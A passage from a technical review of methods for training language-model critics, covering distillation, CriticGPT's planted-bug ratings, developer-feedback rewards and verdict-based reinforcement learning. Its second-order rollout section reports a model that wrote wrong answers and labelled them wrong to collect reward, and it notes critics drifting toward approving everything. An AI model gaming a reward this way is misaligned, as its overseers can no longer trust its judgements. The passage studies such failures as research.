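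Judging critiques by revisions from several models reduces the role of chance. Lan and colleagues compared critiques in pairs and had four models each write eight revisions in response to every critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 preferred also led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on these pairs raised GPT-4's rating of the critiques from 5.71 to 6.07. Without the revision filter, the rating fell to 4.84.

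Critiques that reveal the solution pass a revision filter especially easily. Yang and colleagues saw this when they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, as a critic. It was instructed to stop at the first error but often went on to solve the problem. Its critiques raised a generator's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for critiques from DeepCritic's finished critic. Yang and colleagues list the DeepSeek model's result separately because it depends heavily on the critic's own ability to solve the problems.

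*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) used rules to remove critiques that risked leaking the solution. A rule can easily catch a critique that states the final answer, but it may miss one that works through everything except the last line. A leakage filter also doesn't test whether a critique is accurate. It would keep Critique B, because the two nitpicks about the file function don't leak the solution.

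Agreement between critiques is another possible test, and it needs no answer key. *ConsistRM* uses it as a reward. It turns each critique of an answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then rewards the critiques whose vectors are most similar to the rest. This favours stable judgements, but it can reward a mistake that the model makes every time. Like HelpSteer3's filter for annotators, it may pass over the only critique that identifies a subtle flaw. The four-teacher method of Lan and colleagues avoids this problem by letting GPT-4 accept a flaw that only one model reported, but this makes GPT-4's judgement decisive.

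### Learning from a model's own critiques

The strongest models have no stronger teacher to distill from, but they can still learn from their own critiques if outside information helps separate the good ones from the bad.

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that information is mostly human preferences. The method, Critic-RM, has Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. It keeps a pair of answers only if the one people preferred has the higher average score. This tests the individual critiques only loosely. If the averages are 6.2 and 5.9, all twenty critiques pass, including any that gave the preferred answer a 3. The same model therefore either rates the critiques and keeps the best two or combines the ten into new summaries.

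The model then trains on these critiques and learns to write a critique before predicting a reward. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, it reached 90.5% accuracy with the best-two method and 89.6% with summaries. A standard reward model trained on the same preferences reached 86.4%. Accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues left out either stage of filtering.

A correct solution can help a model write better critiques. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong solutions when given nothing else to work from. In the paper's method, SCRIT, the model first analyzes a correct reference solution to the same problem and notes its key ideas and likely pitfalls. It then checks the solution being critiqued step by step, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected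 solution.

The training input leaves out the reference solution, so the model learns to write the critique from only the problem and the flawed solution, as it will have to do in use. Even though the model writing the training critiques was given the reference, some of its critiques marked every step as correct and the final answer as wrong because it differed from the reference, which is the right verdict but doesn't identify the error.

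To remove these cases, SCRIT has the model judge the corrected solution without the reference and keeps the critique only if the model finds no mistakes. This relies on the same unaided judging that had proved too lenient. The filter kept 342,000 of 665,000 critiques, including 92% of those on simple word problems but only 27% of those on olympiad problems. Removing it lowered the F1 for locating errors by 3.0 points and the accuracy of the corrections by 0.8.

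Tang, Li and colleagues compared three ways for the model to produce its own training critiques:

| Training critiques | Accuracy of corrected solutions | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Written from the solution alone | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Written about errors the model had planted | 49.0% | unstable |
| Written with a reference solution in view | 58.3% | 45.1 |

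Planted errors made the model worse at correcting solutions, because the errors it planted were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. Since a model planted these errors, the result is only weak evidence about the subtler bugs that people planted for CriticGPT.

SCRIT needs no stronger critic, but it does need problems with known answers. It also trains the critic to write out the full correction, which a filter against leakage would reject. Its accuracy scores therefore partly reflect how well the critic solves problems, and they do not measure how well a separate generator could use the critiques.

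### What a student gets from its teacher

In distillation, a few thousand good critiques seem to be enough to teach a model the format and much of its teacher's ability to judge. DeepCritic's student came close to its teacher with 4,500 examples, and the gains in the study by Lan and colleagues levelled off after about 12,000. SCRIT's accuracy was 56.8% with 10,000 examples and 58.3% with 170,000.

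The teacher's blind spots are harder to remove. Filtering can discard a critique that misses a flaw, but it can't supply one that finds it. The remaining data is therefore weighted towards problems the teacher already understands, as SCRIT's low share of olympiad problems shows. A reference solution helps by giving the teacher information it would otherwise lack.

Critiques from a weak model can be worse than no critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques of the answers they had to score. GPT-4-Turbo's critiques made most of them more accurate, while critiques from the much smaller LLaMA2-7B-Chat made a 7B reward model less accurate. These reward models only read critiques, but learning to write critiques like LLaMA2-7B-Chat's probably wouldn't help a critic either.

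Xi and colleagues also point out that a teacher's critiques often differ greatly from what the student would write. A student trained only to continue the teacher's text doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes partway through a critique.

The other mismatch is in the answers under review, since a critic trained on one model's errors may later review answers with different ones. SCRIT's results are somewhat reassuring, because taking all the training solutions from one model instead of seven lowered correction accuracy by less than a point, whichever model it was. But the gain from training depended heavily on the test answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately incorrect solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on solutions by the original model. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 65.8% on those solutions, so there was room for a larger gain.

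### Better verdicts without better revisions

Tang, Xiang and colleagues tested whether distilled critiques help a generator. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before it answers. It critiqued solutions to maths problems, giving its reasoning, a verdict and suggestions for revision. They removed critiques with wrong verdicts and fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on the remaining examples, about 10,000 in total.

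They then tested each critic on AIME25, the 2025 problems from a difficult American school competition. The original version of the same model generated the answers and revised those that the critic judged wrong. For comparison, the original model also critiqued its own answers.

| | Verdict accuracy | Generator's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B** (14.4% before revision) | | |
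| Original model as critic | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned critic | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** (49.2% before revision) | | |
| Original model as critic | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned critic | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For Qwen2.5, verdict accuracy rose by almost 29 percentage points, but accuracy after revision rose by only half a point. For the second model, revisions were slightly worse with the fine-tuned critic. This decline is uncertain because the paper's main results list the original model's figure as 50.0% instead of 52.1%. With either figure, fine-tuning the critic improved revisions only a little, if at all.

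The 80.6% may also overstate the critic's judgement. Qwen2.5 got about 86% of its first answers wrong, so on a representative sample of them a critic could reach 86% verdict accuracy by rejecting every answer. The second model's 78.9% is better evidence of judgement, because about half of that model's answers were right.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues read the critiques and found two weaknesses. Many reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning. Others located the error but gave vague advice or repeated the problem's requirements, which left the generator without a specific change to make. They think supervised training falls short because it gives the critic no feedback on how the generator uses its advice.

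The training data may have contributed to the shallow reasoning. The Qwen2.5 critic was trained only on the text that followed the teacher's long working, and the resulting critiques averaged fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). This can't be the whole explanation, since the second critic wrote much longer critiques and also brought little improvement.

The generator's weakness alone does not explain the lack of benefit, since reinforcement learning later raised Qwen2.5's accuracy after revision to 21.2%. Xie and colleagues had likewise found that warm-starting their code critic on critiques written from test results improved verdicts but not revisions.

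Other supervised data might have produced better results. The filter checked verdicts, format and leakage, but not whether the suggestions helped a generator. A critic trained only on critiques that had led to successful revisions, like those in Xi and colleagues' warm start, might have given more useful advice.

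## Rewarding critiques that human raters prefer

A critic can learn from human ratings which of its own critiques are better, which it cannot learn from example critiques alone. The main example of a critic trained this way is CriticGPT, which reviewed short Python programs written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into most of the programs it trained on before it reviewed them.

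### Planting a bug

The programs were answers to requests that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and cut each to its largest block of code. The contractors came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

Each contractor edited a program to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. One example in the paper is a function that should return `n` separate empty lists:

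```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The edited version returns the same list `n` times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

Contractors then checked the bug against a current critic, which had to miss it in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found it every time, they tried a trickier bug. This rule is lenient, since a bug that the critic finds 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and one that it finds half the time passes 87.5% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but they noticed that it made the bugs harder for both them and the critics to find. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

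### Rating four critiques at once

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited program. Three came from models, and the fourth was a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The form did not show who wrote each critique, though contractors presumably recognised their own words.

The form asked about missed, invented and trivial problems, and also about how concise each critique was. Contractors gave each critique an overall rating relative to the others in its group, from 1 for the worst to 7 for the best, because people rate more consistently within a group than across tasks. They also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague reviewed some of their work. Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, but occasionally preferred a model's critique.

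Token counts in the paper imply that the training data contained about 7,300 human-written critiques, with three model-written ones for each. The human-written critiques averaged 126 tokens, and the model-written ones averaged 310. The researchers also collected ratings for critiques of unedited programs.

### From ratings to a reward

The reward model predicted only the overall ranking, so the instructions for the overall rating mattered a great deal. Contractors were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. The reward model was also trained on as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed.

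The critic then wrote new critiques, which the reward model scored without further help from people. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the model gains from any single update. In its standard form, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability before the update, and $A$ measures how much better the critique scored than expected. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good critique earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. The critic therefore improves in small steps, with fresh critiques between them.

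After training, the researchers could also use the reward model to search for longer critiques that score highly. They report some results for the full version of CriticGPT, which includes this search, and others for the version with reinforcement learning only.

### Why raters need a known bug

Suppose one critique of `n_lists` is that all the lists are the same object, and another is that the function's name is not descriptive. A rater who does not know about the bug has to work out whether the first critique is true, but the contractor who planted the bug can see at once which critique is more useful.

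Raters agreed most often on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and less often on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Their overall preferences were much more consistent when they had a planted bug to refer to. On ordinary ChatGPT answers with low ratings, two raters often disagreed about which critique was better.

Inserting bugs also avoids wasting ratings on programs with no severe flaw. Many ordinary answers have none, so their critiques can differ only in style, minor complaints and false alarms.

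To test the value of planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. But GPT-4, not human raters, judged this comparison. Leaving out the planted bugs also removed most of the training data, so the ablation can't separate the effect of less consistent ratings from the effects of having fewer ratings or fewer flawed programs.

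Knowing about one bug is also not enough to grade every critique, because the program may contain others. The program in the paper's illustration has a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. This drops the last item instead of reversing the list, which would take `[::-1]`. A critique that reported only this error would be correct but would still get the lowest mark for catching the planted bug. Raters could make up for this in the overall rating if they noticed the error themselves.

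### Results on planted bugs

For the main comparison, contractors wrote critiques of programs in which other people had planted bugs. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT caught the most bugs, followed by ChatGPT, which was only prompted to write a critique, and both caught far more than the contractors. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

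The researchers give three reasons for the contractors' weak results, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were very hard to find. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a specialist could do.

Larger models also miss fewer bugs, even without special training. McAleese and colleagues compared prompted ChatGPT models of several sizes with critics trained by reinforcement learning. They extended the ChatGPT trend beyond the largest model they tested, and made a rough estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT without search. The estimate applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on.

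### Two figures of 63%

The researchers also tested the critics on natural bugs, which were errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described. The paper's abstract says that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement gives the same percentage for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. A table in the paper shows that both statements are correct:

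| Critiques of code with natural bugs | Share preferring CriticGPT | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against human contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against prompted ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide but would still lie above 50% in both rows. CriticGPT beat prompted ChatGPT and the contractors by the same margin, so those two were probably about equally good on these programs. On planted bugs, however, raters clearly preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the contractors'. This difference may be partly because the researchers chose only natural bugs that a person had already found, which excluded bugs that people overlook.

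The comparison with ChatGPT also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the production version of ChatGPT was trained with much more data and compute than CriticGPT. The researchers therefore trained another ChatGPT-style model at a scale closer to CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and higher recall than this model.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

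CriticGPT also reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that one person had rated as flawless. The researchers showed an answer and its critique to a second person only if the critique named a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second person decided that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

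The two percentages describe different groups of answers, since the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT named a problem. If it named a problem in half of all answers, the 24% would amount to 12% of the whole set. If it did so in only a quarter, the figure would be 6%, no higher than in the replication. The result shows that the critic can direct reviewers to answers worth rechecking, even outside programming, but not that reviewers with critiques find four times as many errors in the same answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism.

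### What the ratings miss

Raters respond to style as well as substance, and a longer critique has more chances to mention the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch it, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented flaws. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious, even though a reward based on overall ratings could have led it to criticize indiscriminately. Without search, CriticGPT had higher precision than ChatGPT on natural bugs but could be less comprehensive.

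Part of this caution came from the planted bugs, because the critic learned not to report many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. Planted bugs were on average more severe than natural ones and harder for people to find, but they did not cover the same range of errors. The researchers suggest training models to plant more realistic bugs, although SCRIT's results in maths show that model-planted errors can be simple and repetitive.

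Human ratings are also less reliable when a critique makes obscure claims. In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed an encryption program and objected to importing from `Crypto`, claiming that the library's preferred name was `Cryptodome`. It also warned that the program never checked whether anyone had altered the encrypted message. McAleese and colleagues state that at least one of the comments on this program describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not say which. A rater who doesn't know how the library is packaged can't judge the first comment, and may reward it for being confident and specific whether or not it is true. The planted bug helps raters check only the claims about that bug.

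High ratings also don't guarantee that critiques help people reach the right judgement. In one experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had to choose the one that passed all the tests. They had 20 minutes, could not run the code, and received a critique of each solution. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find one that worked but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without search, so the finished version might have done better.

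They also did not test whether critiques helped train a better ChatGPT, which was the project's final goal. Testing this would have required collecting separate training sets with and without the critic, which would have been very expensive.

### Human judgement in later training

Later projects have used human judgement at other points in training. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained the critic by imitation alone and used a reward model only for the editing model. This reward model learned to prefer good human edits over edits that ignored the feedback or left the answer unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, the editing model left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique pointed out clear problems, but it stopped doing so afterwards. The critic had no similar training to discourage comments that offered no advice.

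*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) introduced CoRAL, a system that uses comments from real code reviews instead of ratings. It rewards a generated comment for being close in meaning to what the human reviewer wrote, or for helping a second model fix the code. The first reward needs no new human work, but it gives no credit for finding a valid problem the reviewer missed.

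OpenAI has since built a successor to CriticGPT that can search a whole code repository and run programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. They trained the successor to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, accepting somewhat lower recall, but do not describe the reward.

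In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, said that the new reviewer's comments were hard to rate. The very experienced software engineers OpenAI had hired struggled to judge comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that the model was right. She therefore proposed using developers' responses in everyday work as an additional training signal.

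### Developers as raters

A developer who receives a comment on their own code knows what the code is for and has a reason to judge the comment correctly. They also leave a record of that judgment without extra work, by changing the code or ignoring the comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The share of comments that led to a change was 53% for pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by people and 46% for those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These figures alone can't show whether the comments on the agent's code were worse or its users were less inclined to act on them.

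In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can learn from such records. They collected comments by automated reviewers on public GitHub projects and used a language model to judge whether later changes had addressed each comment. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in two stages, first to imitate comments that developers had acted on, and then on pairs of one such comment and one that developers had ignored. Both comments in a pair came from the same reviewer and the same pull request. Their lengths differed by no more than 20%, which kept the model from just learning to write longer or shorter comments.

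The second stage used DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO applies a reward model's formula and loss to changes in the critic's own probabilities:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta_a-\Delta_i)}}$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the change in the log-probability of the accepted comment since the start of this stage, and $\Delta_i$ is the change for the ignored comment. If the accepted comment has become four times as likely and the ignored comment half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.55, up from 0.50 at the start.

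As a control, Zhang and colleagues swapped the labels so that the model learned to prefer the ignored comments. They measured F1 against the problems that developers fixed. One version of the model received the whole pull request, and the other received only one changed passage and the lines around it.

| Training | F1, whole pull request | F1, one passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.526 |
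| Imitation of accepted comments | 0.562 | 0.413 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 0.563 | 0.495 |
| Imitation, then DPO with swapped labels | 0.502 | 0.409 |

In both versions, training on the correct labels worked better than training on the swapped ones, by 6.1 and 8.6 percentage points. This suggests that a critic can learn something from developers' choices. But DPO added almost nothing to imitation when the model saw the whole pull request, and in the other version the model did worse after both stages than before training. The test covered only 60 pull requests and one training run for each method, so the differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the best score runs from 0.48 to 0.66, which includes every other score for whole pull requests.

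Developers' actions are also an incomplete record of quality. Zhang and colleagues excluded more than half of the pull requests from their main analysis because these showed no human activity after the automated review. A developer may agree with a comment but have no time to act on it, or may fix the problem later in another pull request, and in both cases the comment counts as a failure. Experts who checked 150 comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 tools, developers tended to act on more of a tool's comments when the experts found its comments more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose products it ranks.

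An accepted comment does not always lead to a complete repair, either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and fixing the problem. Published rates measure different events. At Google, developers addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying a model's suggested edit, while at the manufacturer Beko, 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. A developer could replace `startswith()` with `commonpath()` in the file function and close the discussion without fixing the symbolic-link vulnerability. A reward based on the developer's response would count that critique as a success.

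Such a reward would also arrive too late for ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a score soon after the critic writes its critique. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what a developer would do. This model would be similar to CriticGPT's reward model, but its training data would come from code in which nobody had planted a bug and recorded its location.

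## Rewarding correct verdicts

A program can check a critic's verdict on an answer in seconds if researchers already know whether the answer is correct. For a maths problem, a program determines this by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which check whether the code does what it should.

If $z$ is the known label of an answer ("correct" or "incorrect") and $v(c)$ is the verdict at the end of critique $c$, the reward is

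$$r(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(c)=z\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Nothing else in the critique affects the reward. A critique without a readable verdict usually earns 0.

### One training step

With the file function as the answer under review, a training step looks like this:

1. *Label the answer.* A test asks the function for /safedir_backup/keys.txt. The function opens the file when it should refuse, so the label is "incorrect".
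2. *Write critiques.* The critic sees the task and the function but not the test result. It writes eight critiques, of which five end in "incorrect" and three in "correct".
3. *Compute the rewards.* Five critiques earn 1 and three earn 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.
4. *Compute the weights.* GRPO turns these rewards into a weight of about +0.77 for each of the five and −1.29 for each of the three.
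5. *Update the critic.* Training raises the probability of every word in the five critiques and lowers it for every word in the other three.

Using −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict, as in *SWE-Critix*, leaves these weights unchanged, because step 4 cancels any shift or change of scale in the rewards.

### Choosing the answers

Suppose 80% of the training answers are right and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. A critic that always says "correct" earns 0.8 on average. A second critic accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 55% of the wrong ones, so it partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it earns only 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.79. Training would push it towards approving everything. If half the answers were wrong, the second critic would earn 0.70 and the critic that always approves would earn 0.50.

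In general, if $p$ is the share of right answers, $a$ the share of those that the critic accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A critic earns more reward by accepting more answers when $p$ is above one half, and by rejecting more when it is below. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* describes a case where $p$ was below one half. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, got only about 10% of its answers right early in training and 45% later, so a critic trained on a random sample of them would learn to reject too many. With random sampling, the critic's verdicts were right 74.9% of the time on a balanced test. Giving larger rewards for verdicts on the rarer kind of answer raised this to 77.4%, and keeping one right and one wrong answer to each question raised it to 78.6%.

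Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question also keeps a critic from using the question's difficulty to guess the verdict, which balancing the dataset overall does not. A dataset of 500 easy problems with only right answers and 500 hard ones with only wrong answers is balanced, but a critic could earn the full reward by judging how hard each problem looks. For *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) therefore collected 16 solutions to each maths problem and dropped problems that the generator always or never solved. Their critic's accuracy in judging solutions to the 2024 AIME problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and it was lower when they skipped the filter. They also used the AIME problems to choose the best version of the critic, so the 94.5% somewhat overstates its accuracy. *SWE-Critix* balanced its reinforcement-learning data overall but not within each software issue, so its critic could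 still gain by guessing which issues were hard.

The labels must also be right. Suppose a programmer repairs the file function with `commonpath()`, and no test includes a symbolic link. The function passes the tests, so it is labeled correct, and a critic that reports the remaining vulnerability earns a reward of 0.

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) accepted some errors of this kind to save time. They discarded very long test cases, kept at most 30 per problem, and labelled a program "correct" if it passed more than 80% of them. The threshold was meant to protect correct programs that timed out on a few tests. But a program that fails 5 of 30 tests because of a real bug is also labelled correct, so a critic that finds the bug loses reward.

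### Judging a coding agent's work

*SWE-Critix* applies the verdict reward to records of coding agents' work, each up to 64,000 tokens long. The critic, which started from Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters), reads the issue and everything the agent did, then writes an analysis and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent resolved the issue. For the warm start, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained the difference. Reinforcement learning then used only test results. The test set contained 43,445 attempts at issues the critic had not seen.

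| | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 0.3% | 57% |
| After the warm start | 67% | 62% | 66% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 64% | 78% |
| Always answering yes | 100% | 0% | 66% |

(The last row is calculated from the share of successes in the test set.)

The original model labeled only 68 attempts as failures, although 14,704 were, and some of its responses had no readable verdict. The warm start trained it to reject attempts, but it then rejected too many correct ones. Reinforcement learning mostly reduced these false alarms, and the share of failures the model rejected hardly changed.

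Accuracy alone hides much of this, because two thirds of the test attempts were successes. After the warm start, the critic was no more accurate than one that always says yes, although it had learned to recognise most failures. Results also varied across the three collections in the test set. On R2E-Gym, the final critic reached 62%, while always answering yes would have scored 68%. All the attempts came from one agent system running one model, so it is unclear how well the critic would judge other agents. The evaluation covers only the verdicts and leaves the written analyses to future work.

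### Training one model to answer and to critique

Ruan and colleagues used the verdict reward to make models better at programming. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 23,000 programming problems. For 80% of the problems, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed. For the other 20%, the model judged a program written by another model and received a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct.

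On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 54.2% to 56.6% with ordinary training and to 59.0% with the mixture. The researchers used this benchmark to choose the best version of the model, but the mixture also did better on average across all their coding tests, scoring 47.2 against 45.7 for ordinary training. Training on verdicts alone gave an average of 44.5, slightly below the untrained model's 44.8, so practice in judging helped only when combined with practice in writing programs.

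The trained model was still poor at choosing among its own programs. It wrote ten for each problem and judged each one 64 times, but picking the one with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement. Ruan and colleagues think judging practice makes the model reason more thoroughly before it answers, but does not give it a reliable way to check finished work. They do not report how accurate its verdicts were. Only about a third of the other model's programs passed all the tests, and Ruan and colleagues do not mention balancing when they describe the data, so the trained model may have partly learned to say "incorrect".

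Second-order rollout trains a model to critique answers it wrote earlier in training. The model writes five answers to each maths problem, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the five include both right and wrong answers, the method stores one of each. In a later step, the model writes five critiques of each stored answer, and each critique with a correct verdict earns 0.7. The answers and critiques contribute to the same updates.

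The experiments used 16,000 problems and several models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B over five maths tests:

| Rewards during training | Problems solved | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (warm start only) | 41.6% | not reported |
| Verdicts only | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answers only | 56.7% | not reported |
| Answers and verdicts | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Joint training gave the best answers and the best verdicts, and the other models showed the same pattern. Joint training used the same problems as the other methods but more computation, because the model wrote critiques as well as answers and learned more slowly. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 59.6% of verdicts right on a test where guessing would score 50%.

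Critiquing its own answers also let the model exploit the reward. When the researchers rewarded only verdicts but kept drawing fresh answers from the model, it seemed to learn to write wrong answers and earn the reward by labeling them all wrong. Verdict-only training worked better on a fixed set of answers collected in advance. Fresh answers worked better in joint training, where the model loses its reward for answering if the answer is wrong.

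### Critiques inside the reasoning

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique its own solution as it writes. After each reasoning step, the model adds a short comment and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The verdict reward depends only on the last score, which judges the final answer, because a program can check only that score. The weight calculated from this reward applies to the words of all the critiques but not to the reasoning, so the model gets no direct reward for writing a solution that is easy to judge incorrect.

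The 1.5-billion-parameter model was warm-started on 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. It then accepted 98.8% of its right answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward raised the share of wrong answers rejected to 21.2%. Adding the reward raised it to 42.6%, but the share of right answers accepted fell to 89.8%. These figures exclude solutions without a readable verdict, which made up almost half of the total after the warm start and about a fifth after either kind of reinforcement learning.

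The model's comments on individual steps improved too, although no reward depended on them directly. It marked 31.6% of the wrong steps as wrong without the verdict reward and 57.3% with it. GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for this test, and its labels are strict. On one set of problems it called 19.2% of steps wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 called 10.1% wrong. The trained model's overall score hardly changed when Xu and colleagues used Claude's labels instead.

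The critiques can still miss obvious errors. In one solution, the model converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million and marked the step as correct.

### Rewards for finding the wrong step

The direct way to train a critic to locate errors is to reward a correct verdict on each step, but that requires a label for each step. Labels can come from people, as in the PRM800K collection used for DeepCritic, or from a stronger model. A third method, called Monte Carlo estimation, has the generator finish the solution many times from a given step. If $M$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_M$, each 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the step's value is

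$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

A common rule labels a step "correct" if $\hat{Q}$ is above zero. This can mislabel both wrong and correct steps. If a step contains an error but the generator corrects it in two of eight attempts, the value is 0.25 and the step counts as correct. If a step is sound but the rest of the problem is too hard for the generator, the step counts as wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes the underlying objection that a step's correctness does not depend on which model continues from it.

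Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, used such labels to train a critic that reasons about each step before judging it. They also tried labels based on the change in value. If the generator succeeds 75% of the time before a step and 25% after it, the step was probably harmful, even though its value is still above zero. Class balance also mattered. The simple rule labelled 70.2% of one model's steps correct, and in early experiments the critic learned to judge nearly every step correct. Removing some of the correct steps fixed this.

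Xiong and colleagues argue that explicit rewards for steps are critical, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that they are not always necessary. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a critic that writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then judges the final answer, but they reward only that last judgement. They trained it on 3,200 solutions and tested it on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step or accept a sound solution. They report the same F1 score used for DeepCritic.

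| Critic | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people, for each step | 56.5 |
| SCAN, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Monte Carlo, for each step | 61.7 |
| GenPRM-32B | Monte Carlo and a stronger model, for each step | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, verdict reward | final answers only | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, verdict reward | final answers only | 85.2 |

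The table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the critics started from different models and the first two give scores without written reasoning. Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. Two other methods used the same 3,200 final-answer labels and Qwen3-4B-Instruct model without it, and both scored below 30. This may explain why *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), whose models assign each step a probability, finds step labels particularly important for locating errors.

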